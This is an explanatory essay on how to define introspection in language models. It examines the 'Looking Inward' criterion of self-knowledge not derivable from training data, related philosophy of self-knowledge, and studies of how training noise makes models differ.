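# Defining introspection in language models as knowledge not derivable from training data

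## Why a model's statements about itself are hard to interpret

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users can ask a chatbot about itself. In philosophy and psychology, introspection is the way people learn about their own minds from the inside, rather than by watching their own behaviour as a stranger might. It is an open question whether language models can do anything comparable. This is hard to test because a model can produce a true statement about itself in more than one way.

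*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, gives a simple example. The researchers ask a model to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the", and it outputs "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation that includes nothing from the first, they ask the model what the second character of its output would be if it were given that instruction. It correctly answers "i".

The answer may have come from the model's training text. That text may have contained this very sentence, or enough about Arabia around 1931 to make "Kingdom" a good guess. A careful reader of the same text could have named the same letter without ever having used the model. Alternatively, the question may have triggered the computation that normally produces the completion, and the model may have taken the letter from the result. The answer would then depend on the model's own internal state. The letter "i" would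 be the same in both cases, and the grammar of the reply does not distinguish them either, since models trained on human writing easily produce the first person.

### How a language model comes to be

A language model is an arithmetic procedure with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A stack of layers then processes the text, each turning one long list of numbers into another, and the procedure ends with a score for every token that could come next. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and mostly mean these when they refer to a model's internal states.

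At the start the weights hold random values and the output is gibberish. Developers then feed in passages from an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. At each step a training algorithm compares the model's scores with the token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given that token a better score. In symbols:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, Bₜ)

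Here wₜ is the weights at step t, Bₜ is the batch of passages used at that step, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and η is the step size. The collection of text is the training data. The update rule, the step size and the layout of the network are part of the training method.

Chance affects training at several points. A random number generator supplies the starting weights w₀ and usually also decides the order of the examples, which matters because each batch changes the weights that the next one acts on. The hardware adds some randomness too. Computers round numbers, so the sum of three numbers can differ in its last digit depending on which two the machine adds first, and chips that carry out thousands of additions in parallel do not always add in the same order. These differences can grow over many steps. Together, these effects make up training noise,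 which is everything that determines a trained model besides its data and training method. Two models with the same data and method but different noise are usually about equally capable, but they will answer some questions differently, especially where two answers were nearly tied.

This first, long phase is pretraining. Next comes fine-tuning, which is more training of the same general kind on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. To make a chatbot, developers fine-tune the model on good answers to questions, and often also on human ratings, to make highly rated outputs more probable. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model, which may behave slightly differently even on questions the new examples didn't cover.

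When someone uses the finished model, one more random step remains. The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. The user or the operator of the service chooses the temperature for each request, so it is not part of the model's weights.

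Temperature affects what a self-report has to describe. At temperature 0, the question "what would you answer?" has, for practical purposes, one right answer. At higher temperatures the model could give various answers, so a correct self-report would have to describe their distribution. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes on his blog asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, what percentage of the time it would name the octopus as its favourite animal. Grok answered zero and said it would name the crow every time. Anyone could check this by asking Grok its favourite animal a few hundred times in fresh conversations. Even if the claim were true, the check would not show where Grok's figure came from.

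### What people know of their own minds

Human introspection has a long literature but no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024) gives three minimum conditions: the process must aim at judgements about a mind rather than the outside world, the mind must be one's own, and the judgements must concern what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Many philosophers add conditions, such as that the judgement be direct or that it detect a state that existed before the person looked.

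Philosophers use the term privileged access for the advantage people are supposed to have over everyone else in knowing their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* separates the claim that self-knowledge is especially secure from the claim that people acquire some of it by a method that works only in the first person. One can accept the second claim without the first. The philosopher Crispin Wright offered the example of a person looking into a kaleidoscope, who has a view that nobody else in the room shares. That person may still misdescribe the pattern because of an afterimage or undiagnosed colour blindness, and someone who knows how the kaleidoscope is built might describe it better. Wright thought self-knowledge was more secure than this, but philosophers who liken introspection to perception tend to find the comparison fair. On their view, a language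 model could have access to itself that outsiders lack and still often be wrong.

The main dispute is over how directly people can access their own mental states. On self-detection accounts, some process in the brain registers a mental state roughly as the eye registers a colour. Nichols and Stich, for example, proposed a mechanism that copies the belief that P and stores a new belief, "I believe that P". On rival accounts, people know their own minds largely as they know other people's, by applying a theory of how minds work to the evidence. Someone who notices that she keeps driving across town for Thai food concludes that she likes it, and her passenger could conclude the same.

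Much of the experimental case for inference goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. Instead, they said things like Tide was the best-known brand or the one their mothers used.

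Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position consult a theory about what usually causes such choices. They also held that even a correct report is correct only because the theory happens to fit the case. If so, accuracy does not prove introspection, in people or anything else. A better test is to compare people's reports with outsiders' guesses. In 1977, Nisbett and Bellows had participants judge a job applicant and then say which facts had influenced them. Other people, who had not judged the applicant, guessed what the influences would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sets of ratings were very close, so the participants showed little sign of knowing more about these influences than a bystander could have guessed.

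These studies support only limited conclusions. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to go wrong, though they admit that their own predictions about the influences were no better than their subjects' reports. Knowing what caused a choice is also different from knowing what one is choosing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who use the stocking study test people on the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people may know their present attitudes and sensations with near certainty. Schwitzgebel (2008) doubts part of this in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, arguing that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience, such as how much of their visual field is clear, even after long reflection in favourable conditions.

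People disagree about what introspection is in humans, and the disagreement carries over when researchers apply the word to language models. Someone who doubts that humans have direct access to their own mental states may accept that a model introspects if it applies a good theory to itself, but those who think of introspection as detection will want a link from the model's internal state to its report.

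### Training data as the rival explanation

The bystanders in the job-applicant study had only their general knowledge of people to go on. A language model's training data contains that knowledge, along with a vast number of people's descriptions of their own minds. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The response listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last step included the claim that Gemini had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. The list is a plausible description of how a human poet works, and Comșa and Shanahan think its most likely source, by far, is imitation of human self-reports. The false detail pointed to imitation in this case, but imitation can also produce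 true statements, which offer no such clue.

Perez and Long (2023) took up this problem in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* because they hoped to use self-reports as evidence of whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that it deserves moral consideration for its own sake, as a dog plausibly does. We usually find out whether a person is in pain by asking them. In a survey they cite, consciousness scientists placed more confidence in people's self-reports than in behavioural or neural measures of conscious perception.

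Perez and Long argue that the sentence "I am in pain" from a current language model is hardly evidence of pain. The pretraining text is full of people reporting pain, and it also contains papers about AI consciousness and science fiction about AIs. During fine-tuning, human raters may reward or punish claims to have feelings. Explicit instructions can also shape what the model outputs about itself. Any of these influences could produce the sentence whether or not the model was in a state that could properly be called pain, which is why Perez and Long call existing self-reports spurious. They use the term "extrospection" for inference from this kind of external data, and contrast it with introspective evidence, which comes from an assessment of internal states.

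Their remedy starts with questions about the model whose answers researchers can find out, such as "How accurate are you on this topic?", "What would your response to this question be?" and "Which text in the input most influenced your answer?" Developers would train a model on many such questions, hold back whole categories, and then test whether its accuracy carried over to those categories. Only after that would they ask about pain, desire or consciousness, where nobody knows the correct answers. In a partial precedent from 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to state in words how likely it was to answer a question correctly.

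Training of this sort could still teach the wrong skill, so Perez and Long would try to prevent the model from getting the answers in two other ways. It could infer them from text, such as descriptions of its own architecture or of similar models. It could also draw conclusions about itself from its own earlier output, much as the woman in the car does about Thai food.

Perez and Long also propose a control. Researchers train one model on questions such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and a second on versions that need no introspection, with "the" in place of "your". They then divide the first model's likelihood of claiming a state such as consciousness by the second's. Perez and Long would attribute any excess above 1 to introspective evidence. This interpretation depends heavily on how well the two training sets match, and they ask for sets as similar as possible.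 Even so, practice at answering questions about "you" might make a model more likely to claim states of every kind, true or not, which would also raise the ratio.

The more direct approach is to filter out every document that mentions consciousness or feeling, but a model trained on the remainder might be unable to report a conscious state if it had one. A lighter filter would leave much of this information in, since even poems about sadness and love contain it. Perez and Long ran no experiments, and they wrote that they were not confident self-reports could become reliable enough to be useful. Both later co-wrote *Looking Inward*, which left the pretraining data as it was and used an outsider for comparison, as Nisbett and Bellows had done with people.

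In that comparison, the target model, or M1, is the model whose knowledge of itself is in question. The external predictor, or M2, is another model, or any outsider, that tries to state the same facts about M1. In the example of the Kingdom of Nejd, M1 produced the completion, and M2 might be a different model, fine-tuned on many examples of M1's behaviour, that has to name the second character of this particular output. If M2 also answers "i", M1's correct answer gives no reason to think its knowledge came from within. If M2 keeps failing where M1 succeeds, M1 may be using something other than the information they share, or M2 may be worse at using the information it has. How much M2 may know, and how well it must reason, depends on what one takes introspection to exclude. In 2024, Binder and colleagues proposed that it exclude whatever can be derived from the training data.

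## The definition by facts not derivable from training data

Binder and colleagues released *Looking Inward* as a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. Both versions define introspection identically, as language models' ability to access facts about themselves that "cannot be derived (logically or inductively) from their ...".

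"Logically" covers deduction. If the training data state that every model from a certain company refuses to give medical advice, and that M1 comes from that company, it follows that M1 refuses. "Inductively" covers generalisation from examples, as when a thousand transcripts of M1 choosing the cautious option make it likely that M1 will do so again. The word "alone" limits the exclusion to facts that the training data are enough to establish. Excluding every fact the data had influenced would exclude nearly everything, because nearly everything a model does depends on its training data in some way. Read literally, the definition requires strict non-derivability, meaning that no reasoner could get from the data to the fact, however much computation it had.

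The preprint continues with the words "More precisely" and gives two clauses. M1 accesses a fact F by introspection if:

1. M1 correctly reports F when someone asks about it.
2. A stronger language model, M2, does not report F when it has M1's training data and receives the same question.

The preprint adds that M2 may use the data for in-context learning as well as fine-tuning. In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Together, the clauses form the stronger-predictor criterion. M2 has to be stronger so that its failure is not simply due to worse reasoning.

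The definition does not specify how M1 comes to know F. The researchers acknowledge that it "just rules out certain sources". The preprint's abstract also requires that the knowledge originate from internal states, but the definition omits this condition. Without it, a lucky guess can satisfy the definition. Suppose M1 has to state whether its answer to some question would be an even or an odd number. It guesses "even" and is right, while M2 guesses "odd". M1 then meets both clauses. In their experiments, Binder and colleagues deal with this problem in practice by averaging over many questions and checking that M1 does better than it would by always giving the most common answer. The criterion is therefore useful for assessing a model's record over many questions, but hardly useful for assessing a single report.

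### Three examples

The preprint applies the definition to three statements. The first is "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6", which resembles the questions in the experiments, many of which ask for the second character of an output. The statement passes clause 1 because M1 can report it correctly, but it fails clause 2 because the calculation is so easy that many models would give the same answer.

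The statement is also not about M1. The one-sentence definition covers only facts that a model accesses about itself, but the two clauses after it do not repeat this restriction. If M1 happened to get a long multiplication right and the generally stronger M2 got it wrong, the clauses alone would count M1's answer as introspective knowledge. They therefore have to be read together with the restriction in the one-sentence definition.

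"I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is a statement about the model that produces it. It is true if that model is GPT-4o and fails clause 1 if it is any other model. Even from GPT-4o, it probably fails clause 2, because the model's name is likely to be in the fine-tuning data or in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the conversation. Read literally, the one-sentence definition excludes a name in the fine-tuning data but not one in the system prompt, which is not training data. Clause 2 excludes the name in the system prompt too, provided that "the same query" includes the prompt. Binder and colleagues seem to intend this, because they write in an appendix to the published paper that the definition covers a model's current context as well as its training data.

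Whether the last statement, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication", which appears only in the preprint, counts as introspective depends on M1's training data. If the data included a lot of negative feedback on M1's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback, and clause 2 excludes the statement. If there was no such feedback, the statement "could be introspective". *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' forum post summarising the preprint, lists all three statements as "negative examples", which fits this one only if the feedback exists. "Could" is the right word because, even without the feedback, M2 might have learned that language models in general multiply badly and inferred the statement from that.

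This example also shows a problem with giving both models the same question. Suppose M2 is excellent at multiplication and someone asks it, "Are you bad at 3-digit multiplication?" If M2 truthfully answers no, it fails to report the fact about M1, although it may have everything it needs to work that fact out. Clause 2 works as intended only if M2 takes "you" to mean M1. For the published paper, Binder and colleagues checked the effect of this wording by replacing "you" with "another model" in the training prompts of one external predictor, and its accuracy hardly changed.

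### Facts that the data imply

A model can also produce true statements that appear nowhere in its training data but don't meet the definition, because they can be derived from that data. Models do this through what researchers call out-of-context reasoning, combining separate pieces of training data into a new fact without having any of those pieces in the prompt.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction of an unnamed "City 50337" from well-known cities. One statement gives the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km. No single statement identifies the city, but a handful of distances together are enough to identify it as Paris. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not simply match a familiar number. When asked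 after training which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there, the model answered correctly at well above the baseline rate.

Each task has a hidden value z, training documents that each depend on z, and test questions that a model can answer well only if it has learned z. In another task, z was the bias of a coin. The model saw individual flips and could then state that the probability of heads was 0.7. In a third task, z was a mathematical function. From examples such as f(19) = 6, the model worked out that f divides by three and rounds down.

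Binder and colleagues distinguish introspection from out-of-context reasoning by whether the training data alone logically or probabilistically imply the new fact, as they do only in out-of-context reasoning. Finding Paris from the list of distances is out-of-context reasoning, because someone else with the same list could also find it.

A model may infer facts about itself in this way. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models can describe the behaviour that their fine-tuning is teaching them, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as inductive out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on examples that all show cautious choices but never contain the word "cautious", and then say that it is cautious when asked what it is like. This is a true statement about the model that nobody had written down, but a person who read the examples would come to the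 same conclusion, so the model has not introspected by the definition of Binder and colleagues.

The definition gives this verdict whether the model worked out that it is cautious from its examples or had some way of registering its own tendencies and used that, because the data imply the fact in both cases. Binder and colleagues describe their definition as ruling out sources of knowledge, but clause 2 rules out facts, however the model came to know them. A model that read its own internal states perfectly would get no credit for reporting anything that an outsider could also infer. This conservative criterion is reasonable in a test meant to convince sceptics, but it makes a failure poor evidence that a model cannot introspect.

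*Connecting the Dots* shows that the criterion can also err in the other direction, by accepting facts that the training data do imply. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it had with fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. GPT-4, a stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all the tasks where they compared the two. Even with fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

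The comparison was somewhat unfair to the prompt method, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents and the researchers did not let the model reason step by step about the documents in its prompt. Still, the data implied Paris, and whether a model answered "Paris" depended on the model and how it received the data. If GPT-3.5 with the distances in its prompt had served as M2, its failure would have wrongly suggested that the data did not imply the answer.

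### What the definition lets in

The definition does not specify how a model must arrive at the knowledge, so quite simple processes can satisfy it. A commenter on the researchers' forum post raised this about a question that asks what the third letter of the model's response would be if someone asked it for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The commenter suggested that fine-tuning might simply teach a model to ignore the hypothetical and read this as "What is the third letter of the next country?" The model would then pick a country and find the third letter of its name. The commenter considered this ordinary two-step reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president, and not introspection.

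One of the researchers had told an earlier critic in the thread that they were not claiming anything "very self-aware and sophisticated", and that the main thing was to show introspection "according to our definition". Another argued that even the humble strategy can teach a model something about itself, depending on the question. Practically every model would name Paris as the capital of France, so that answer reveals little about a particular model, but models differ on whether they would recommend charging customers a subscription fee, so that answer reveals more. Clause 2 makes the same distinction, since M2 could easily report the answer about France.

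The researchers conjecture that the mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then computes a property of that answer. It is hard to see how this differs from what the commenter described. The two sides seem to agree fairly closely on what the model may be doing, but to disagree about whether it should be called introspection.

In the appendix to the published paper, Binder and colleagues compare their definition with the Stanford Encyclopedia's three minimum conditions. They concede that their definition is broader than the condition that introspection concern a mind, because it covers any fact about the model, not only mental ones. A model that reported its own number of layers without learning it from its data would qualify, but few people would call it introspection if someone could sense their own blood type. The researchers answer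 that their tests concern how a model would respond to a given prompt, which for a language model is mental or close to it.

They take clause 2 to meet the condition that the mind be one's own, because the clause requires that another model be unable to report the fact. This is only partly convincing, because the clause compares what two models can report, while the philosophical condition concerns whose mind the report is about. Here again, the phrase "facts about themselves" is mainly what meets the condition.

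They address the requirement that the judgement concern the present or the very recent past by arguing that a model has no memory apart from its training data and its current context. If M1 had learned F by observing its own past behaviour, the observation would be in the training data, and M2 could use it too. In their view, lasting traits such as a model's values still count, provided the model examines them as they are now rather than recalling them.

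### From the preprint to the published paper

The one-sentence definition is the same in both versions, but much of the wording around it differs.

| Passage | Preprint, October 2024 | ICLR paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Defines introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and not from training data | Treats knowledge beyond the training data as something that introspection would demonstrate |
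| Opening question | Do models have self-knowledge that is not "inferable" from the data? | Do they have self-knowledge that is not "easily inferred" from it? |
| Words that introduce the two clauses | "More precisely" | "a closely related criterion that can be empirically measured" |
| How M2 may use M1's data | Fine-tuning and in-context learning | No longer specifies |
| What M2's failure proves | No comment | A footnote calls it informative, but not proof |
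| Examples | Arithmetic, the model's name, skill at multiplication | Arithmetic, the model's name |

The most consequential change is to the words that introduce the two clauses. "More precisely" makes the clauses a fuller statement of the definition, so if M1 reports a fact and M2 does not, M1 has introspected by definition. A "closely related criterion" is a test for introspection, and it can be wrong. The new footnote describes one way this can happen: M2's failure "does not prove that F cannot be logically derived from the data". This is surely the better account, because in the case of City 50337 the data imply a fact and some models still fail to report it.

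Binder and colleagues do not use the more careful wording throughout the published paper. In the introduction, they still claim that language models can acquire knowledge that "cannot be inferred from their training data", and that M1 knows things about its own behaviour that M2 "cannot know". An experiment in which M2 failed supports the weaker claim that M2 did not know them. On their conference poster, they return to the short, strict definition of introspection as acquiring knowledge "not contained in or inferable from training data". In the milder abstract on the conference's website, they describe introspection as a capability of privileged access, which would show, if models had it, that they can acquire such knowledge.

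The weaker wording was not entirely new in 2025. Binder and colleagues had written in the preprint, in a passage on honesty, that introspection provides self-knowledge that is "not easily inferrable" from training data. The passage remains in the published paper's appendix. It begins with the strong claim that a model's training data do not completely determine which kinds of question it can answer. The example that follows is weaker. The researchers write that someone with all the training data of a leading model "may find it impractical" to predict from them what the model knows in every domain. A footnote explains that the data are vast and varied, and that training another such model on them is often infeasible.

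If the obstacle is the cost of training another model, an outsider with enough money could train one, and the knowledge would be derivable after all. The two versions therefore contain three claims of different strength about what a model knows of itself: that nobody can derive it from the data, that deriving it is impractical, and that one particular stronger model did not report it. The experiments directly test only the last claim, and they do so imperfectly, because M2 had many examples of M1's behaviour rather than M1's full training data. The researchers assumed the two were roughly equivalent for this purpose.

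Some later work puts the question in a form closer to the experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, asks, for example, whether a model has a kind of access to its inner states that an external observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Unlike the definition in *Looking Inward*, this question does not require settling what could in principle be derived from the training data. A fact can meet the *Looking Inward* definition only if something besides the training data also shapes the model.

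## The objection that data and noise fix everything about a model

In October 2024, a reader of the researchers' forum post argued that their definition, as worded, looked "impossible to satisfy". The entire model is in a sense "logically derived" from its training data, the reader wrote, so anyone could in principle derive its output on any prompt from the data too. To the reader, the definition sounded like a hypothesis of "strong emergence, i.e. magic". The reader asked why the researchers had included non-derivability, and whether they meant something like "cannot be derived quickly, for example without training a whole new model".

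Philosophers call a property of a whole strongly emergent if the parts completely determine it but nobody could deduce it from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the most developed early version of this idea to C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that such a deduction would fail "even in theory", however much one knew about the parts in isolation or in other combinations. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, contrast this with weak emergence in the computational sense, where the outcome is predictable but incompressible, meaning roughly that one has to work through the whole process to find out how it ends. They mention that Bedau finds strong emergence mysterious, whereas Chalmers thinks consciousness is a clear case of it. A language model looks like a poor candidate for strong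 emergence, since its training consists of arithmetic that anyone with enough time could repeat.

One of the researchers replied that a model does not come purely from its data, because training is noisy and starts from random weights. The researcher conceded that someone with those initial weights could, "with large amounts of time and computation" and in a deterministic world, simulate the resulting model perfectly. But M2, the stronger predictor in the criterion, "arguably falls well short" of someone who can simulate all of training, the researcher said, even though it might be considerably more powerful than M1. The researcher explained that introspective facts can be settled only by reference to the model itself, and not by asking, say, what a reasonable person would do in the same situation.

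The reply appeals to noise that the data do not contain, the computation needed to simulate a model, and the limits of the particular outsider in the test. Each defence would lead to a different definition of introspection, with a different set of facts that a model can introspect on.

### The argument in steps

D stands for the training data, s for the training noise and T for the training method. With the noise added, the reader's argument goes as follows.

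1. The method, applied to the data and the noise, produces exactly one model: M = T(D, s).
2. Any fact F about how the model behaves is a function of the model: F = g(M).
3. So F = g(T(D, s)), and someone who knows D, s and T can compute F.

In the notation of information theory, the conclusion is H(F | D, s) = 0, with T taken as known. H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If F can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

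H(F) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The term after the vertical bar is what the observer already knows.

Step 1 follows from the definition of training noise and doesn't require a deterministic world. If some of the noise is physically random, nobody could have predicted it, but a complete record of it would still be enough to reconstruct the model.

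Step 2 needs more care, because at a temperature above 0 the weights fix only the probabilities of the replies. One of the researchers remarked in the forum thread that OpenAI's models are not quite deterministic through the company's interface even at temperature 0, probably because of how the servers batch requests. The researchers tried to allow for this by sampling repeatedly, but it still limits how well any model can predict itself. This randomness does not save the definition from the objection, because M1 cannot know the result of a future draw either. One can take F to be a fact about the probabilities instead.

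The argument therefore shows that an outsider could derive any fact about the model, provided the outsider has the noise s. Without s it fails, and the reader's original wording mentioned only the data. An outsider can also learn little about the training method T from the data. Someone who had all the text that Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models could not tell from it whether the network had 8 billion weights or 405 billion. If "from their training data alone" excluded knowledge of the method, many facts about a model would be non-derivable simply because the outsider didn't know T, so a sensible reading has to give the outsider T as well. That leaves open whether the outsider also knows the noise and how much it can compute.

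| What the outsider may use | Facts about M1 that escape it |
|---|---|
| Data, method and noise, with unlimited computation | None |
| Data and method, with unlimited computation but no knowledge of the noise | Facts that vary between training runs |
| The same material, with limited computation | Facts that cost too much to work out |
| Whatever one named predictor has and can do | Facts that this predictor gets wrong |

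If the outsider knows the noise and can compute without limit, the objection is right and nothing can satisfy the definition. But the same standard would rule out human introspection. Suppose a person's body, her history and some chance events together fix everything she will think and feel. An observer who knew all of this and could compute its consequences could work out that she has a headache. It would be strange to conclude that she has no special way of knowing about it herself. Privileged access is an advantage over outsiders who exist or could exist, and an outsider who can compute everything she thinks and feels is not a useful comparison.

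Retraining M1 and then questioning the copy seems to count as a logical derivation, because it is a chain of calculations that starts with the data and ends with the answer. Someone could argue that this derives nothing and instead settles the question "by reference to the model itself," which is the researcher's phrase for the only way to settle certain facts. But if retraining doesn't count as a derivation because it takes too many steps, the definition depends on a limit to computation and should state one.

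### An outsider who does not know the noise

The reply's first defence was that noise makes the data insufficient. To see what this amounts to, imagine that a developer trains the same network 1,000 times on the same data, changing only the noise, and puts one question to each of the resulting models. Of these, 620 answer A and 380 answer B. For an outsider who knows all of this but not which run produced M1, the uncertainty about M1's answer is

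H(F | D) = −(0.62 × log₂ 0.62 + 0.38 × log₂ 0.38) ≈ 0.96 bits

The outsider's best guess is A, which is right 62% of the time. More intelligence or computation won't improve this guess, because the data are the same for every run. If the outsider learns the noise that went into M1, it can retrain M1 exactly and be certain of the answer, so the entropy falls to 0.

Suppose that the developer asks each of the 1,000 models what it would answer. If they all say "A", they are right 62% of the time, which the outsider can match. If instead 90% of the models in each group predict their own answer correctly, they exceed the limit for every possible reasoner with the same data. Their predictions must draw on something that differs from run to run. Hearing such a prediction reduces an outsider's uncertainty by about half a bit, from 0.96 bits to about 0.45.

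In one respect, this test is better than a comparison with M2. Predicting the most common answer among models trained on the same data with different noise achieves the highest accuracy anyone could reach from the data, whereas M2's failure shows only what M2 could not do. The difficulty is training enough models.

Binder and colleagues sometimes seem to have had something like this in mind. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* describes a model that might give people true information about itself even when that information "varies between LLMs and is not fully specified by their training ...". On this reading, a model can meet the definition without magic, because the information missing from the training data is in the noise.

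However, it has the odd consequence that no model can introspect on a fact that is the same in every run. If all 1,000 models answer A, then H(F | D) = 0, the outsider always guesses correctly, and no model can introspect on its answer, even if it has an excellent internal mechanism for detecting it. Similarly, nearly everyone who touches a hot stove finds it painful, and a physiologist could predict this of a person without meeting her, but she still learns that it hurts by feeling it.

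Whether M1 counts as introspecting also depends on models that have no connection with it. Two training set-ups could produce models with identical weights. If one set-up nearly always leads to answer A and the other does so only 62% of the time, the same internal process would count as introspection in one model but not in the other. This is strange for a definition of a mental capacity. It would also matter in practice for Perez and Long, who hoped eventually to ask models about pain and desire. If training on human text reliably gave every model the same desires, no model could introspect on them by this definition.

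A defender could answer that facts which vary between runs are just good test material. Researchers would use them to establish that a model's reports track its own state, then trust the same mechanism on facts that don't vary. That is a reasonable experiment, and it resembles Perez and Long's plan to start with questions whose answers people can check. But it makes non-derivability a property of the test questions rather than part of the definition of introspection.

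### How much training runs differ

Under this reading, how much knowledge counts as introspective depends on how much models differ when only the training noise changes. Researchers have studied this mostly in small models, because it requires repeating the training many times.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compare fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens long. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the documents. Models of the same size scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs at the largest size whose training error had spiked.

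They gave different answers to the individual questions, however. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Some of this disagreement must come from questions too hard for such small models, where the choice is close to a guess. Still, which way a model guesses is a fact about that model that the data do not determine.

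Models trained on the same text can become less alike as they learn more from it. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from five of the ten seeds at each size, at various points in training. The models first grew more similar, while they were learning little more than how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though all of them were still getting better at predicting text. Later the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones never did.

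The models from different seeds came to agree about frequent words and function words such as "the", but much less about nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended up less alike than before training, when each gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. Many of the self-prediction questions in *Looking Inward* depend on the kinds of words that varied more between models. Two models might well agree that a noun should follow "Early in 1931, the" but disagree about whether it should be "Kingdom".

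Grammar is more stable across runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests whether models give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, using three seeds and more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The gap between the best and worst learning scores among the three seeds had a median of 0.020. It tended to be larger for the few phenomena that the models handled badly, such as one with a gap of 0.177 and an accuracy of only 75%. If introspection required facts that vary between runs, a model could therefore introspect on little of its grammatical competence. However, runs with similar scores can still give different answers to particular sentences, as they did in *PolyPythias*.

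Noise can also determine whether a model has an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Networks in one cluster could handle the longer sums and those in the other mostly could not, although both had the same data and settings.

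They found the same split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. Training it repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they randomised its last layers 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to 0%. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 versions learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%.

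This bears on the preprint's statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" and on its claim that training data do not completely determine which kinds of question a model can answer. The claim appears to be true, at least for models near the size at which an ability first becomes learnable. An outsider with all the data could say only how likely such a model is to have the ability. One cause, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), is that abilities appear abruptly and at unpredictable moments in training, when a model learns the attention patterns that a task needs. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. The paper bases this finding on ten runs at each of the same five sizes as *PolyPythias*.

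Fine-tuning adds variation of its own. Much of the older evidence concerns BERT, an earlier Google language model that researchers mostly fine-tuned to classify text. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2023) cites a finding that a new fine-tuning seed changes about 8% of answers on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied the initial weights and the order of the examples separately and showed that both sources of noise matter. Some initial weights and some orders made a model much more likely to end up little better than one that always gives the most common answer.

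In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on over 90% of test examples in nearly every task, and different pretraining seeds lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points. The effect was much larger on test sets that did not resemble the fine-tuning data. The noise may therefore matter most for the unusual hypothetical questions that researchers like to use in tests of self-knowledge.

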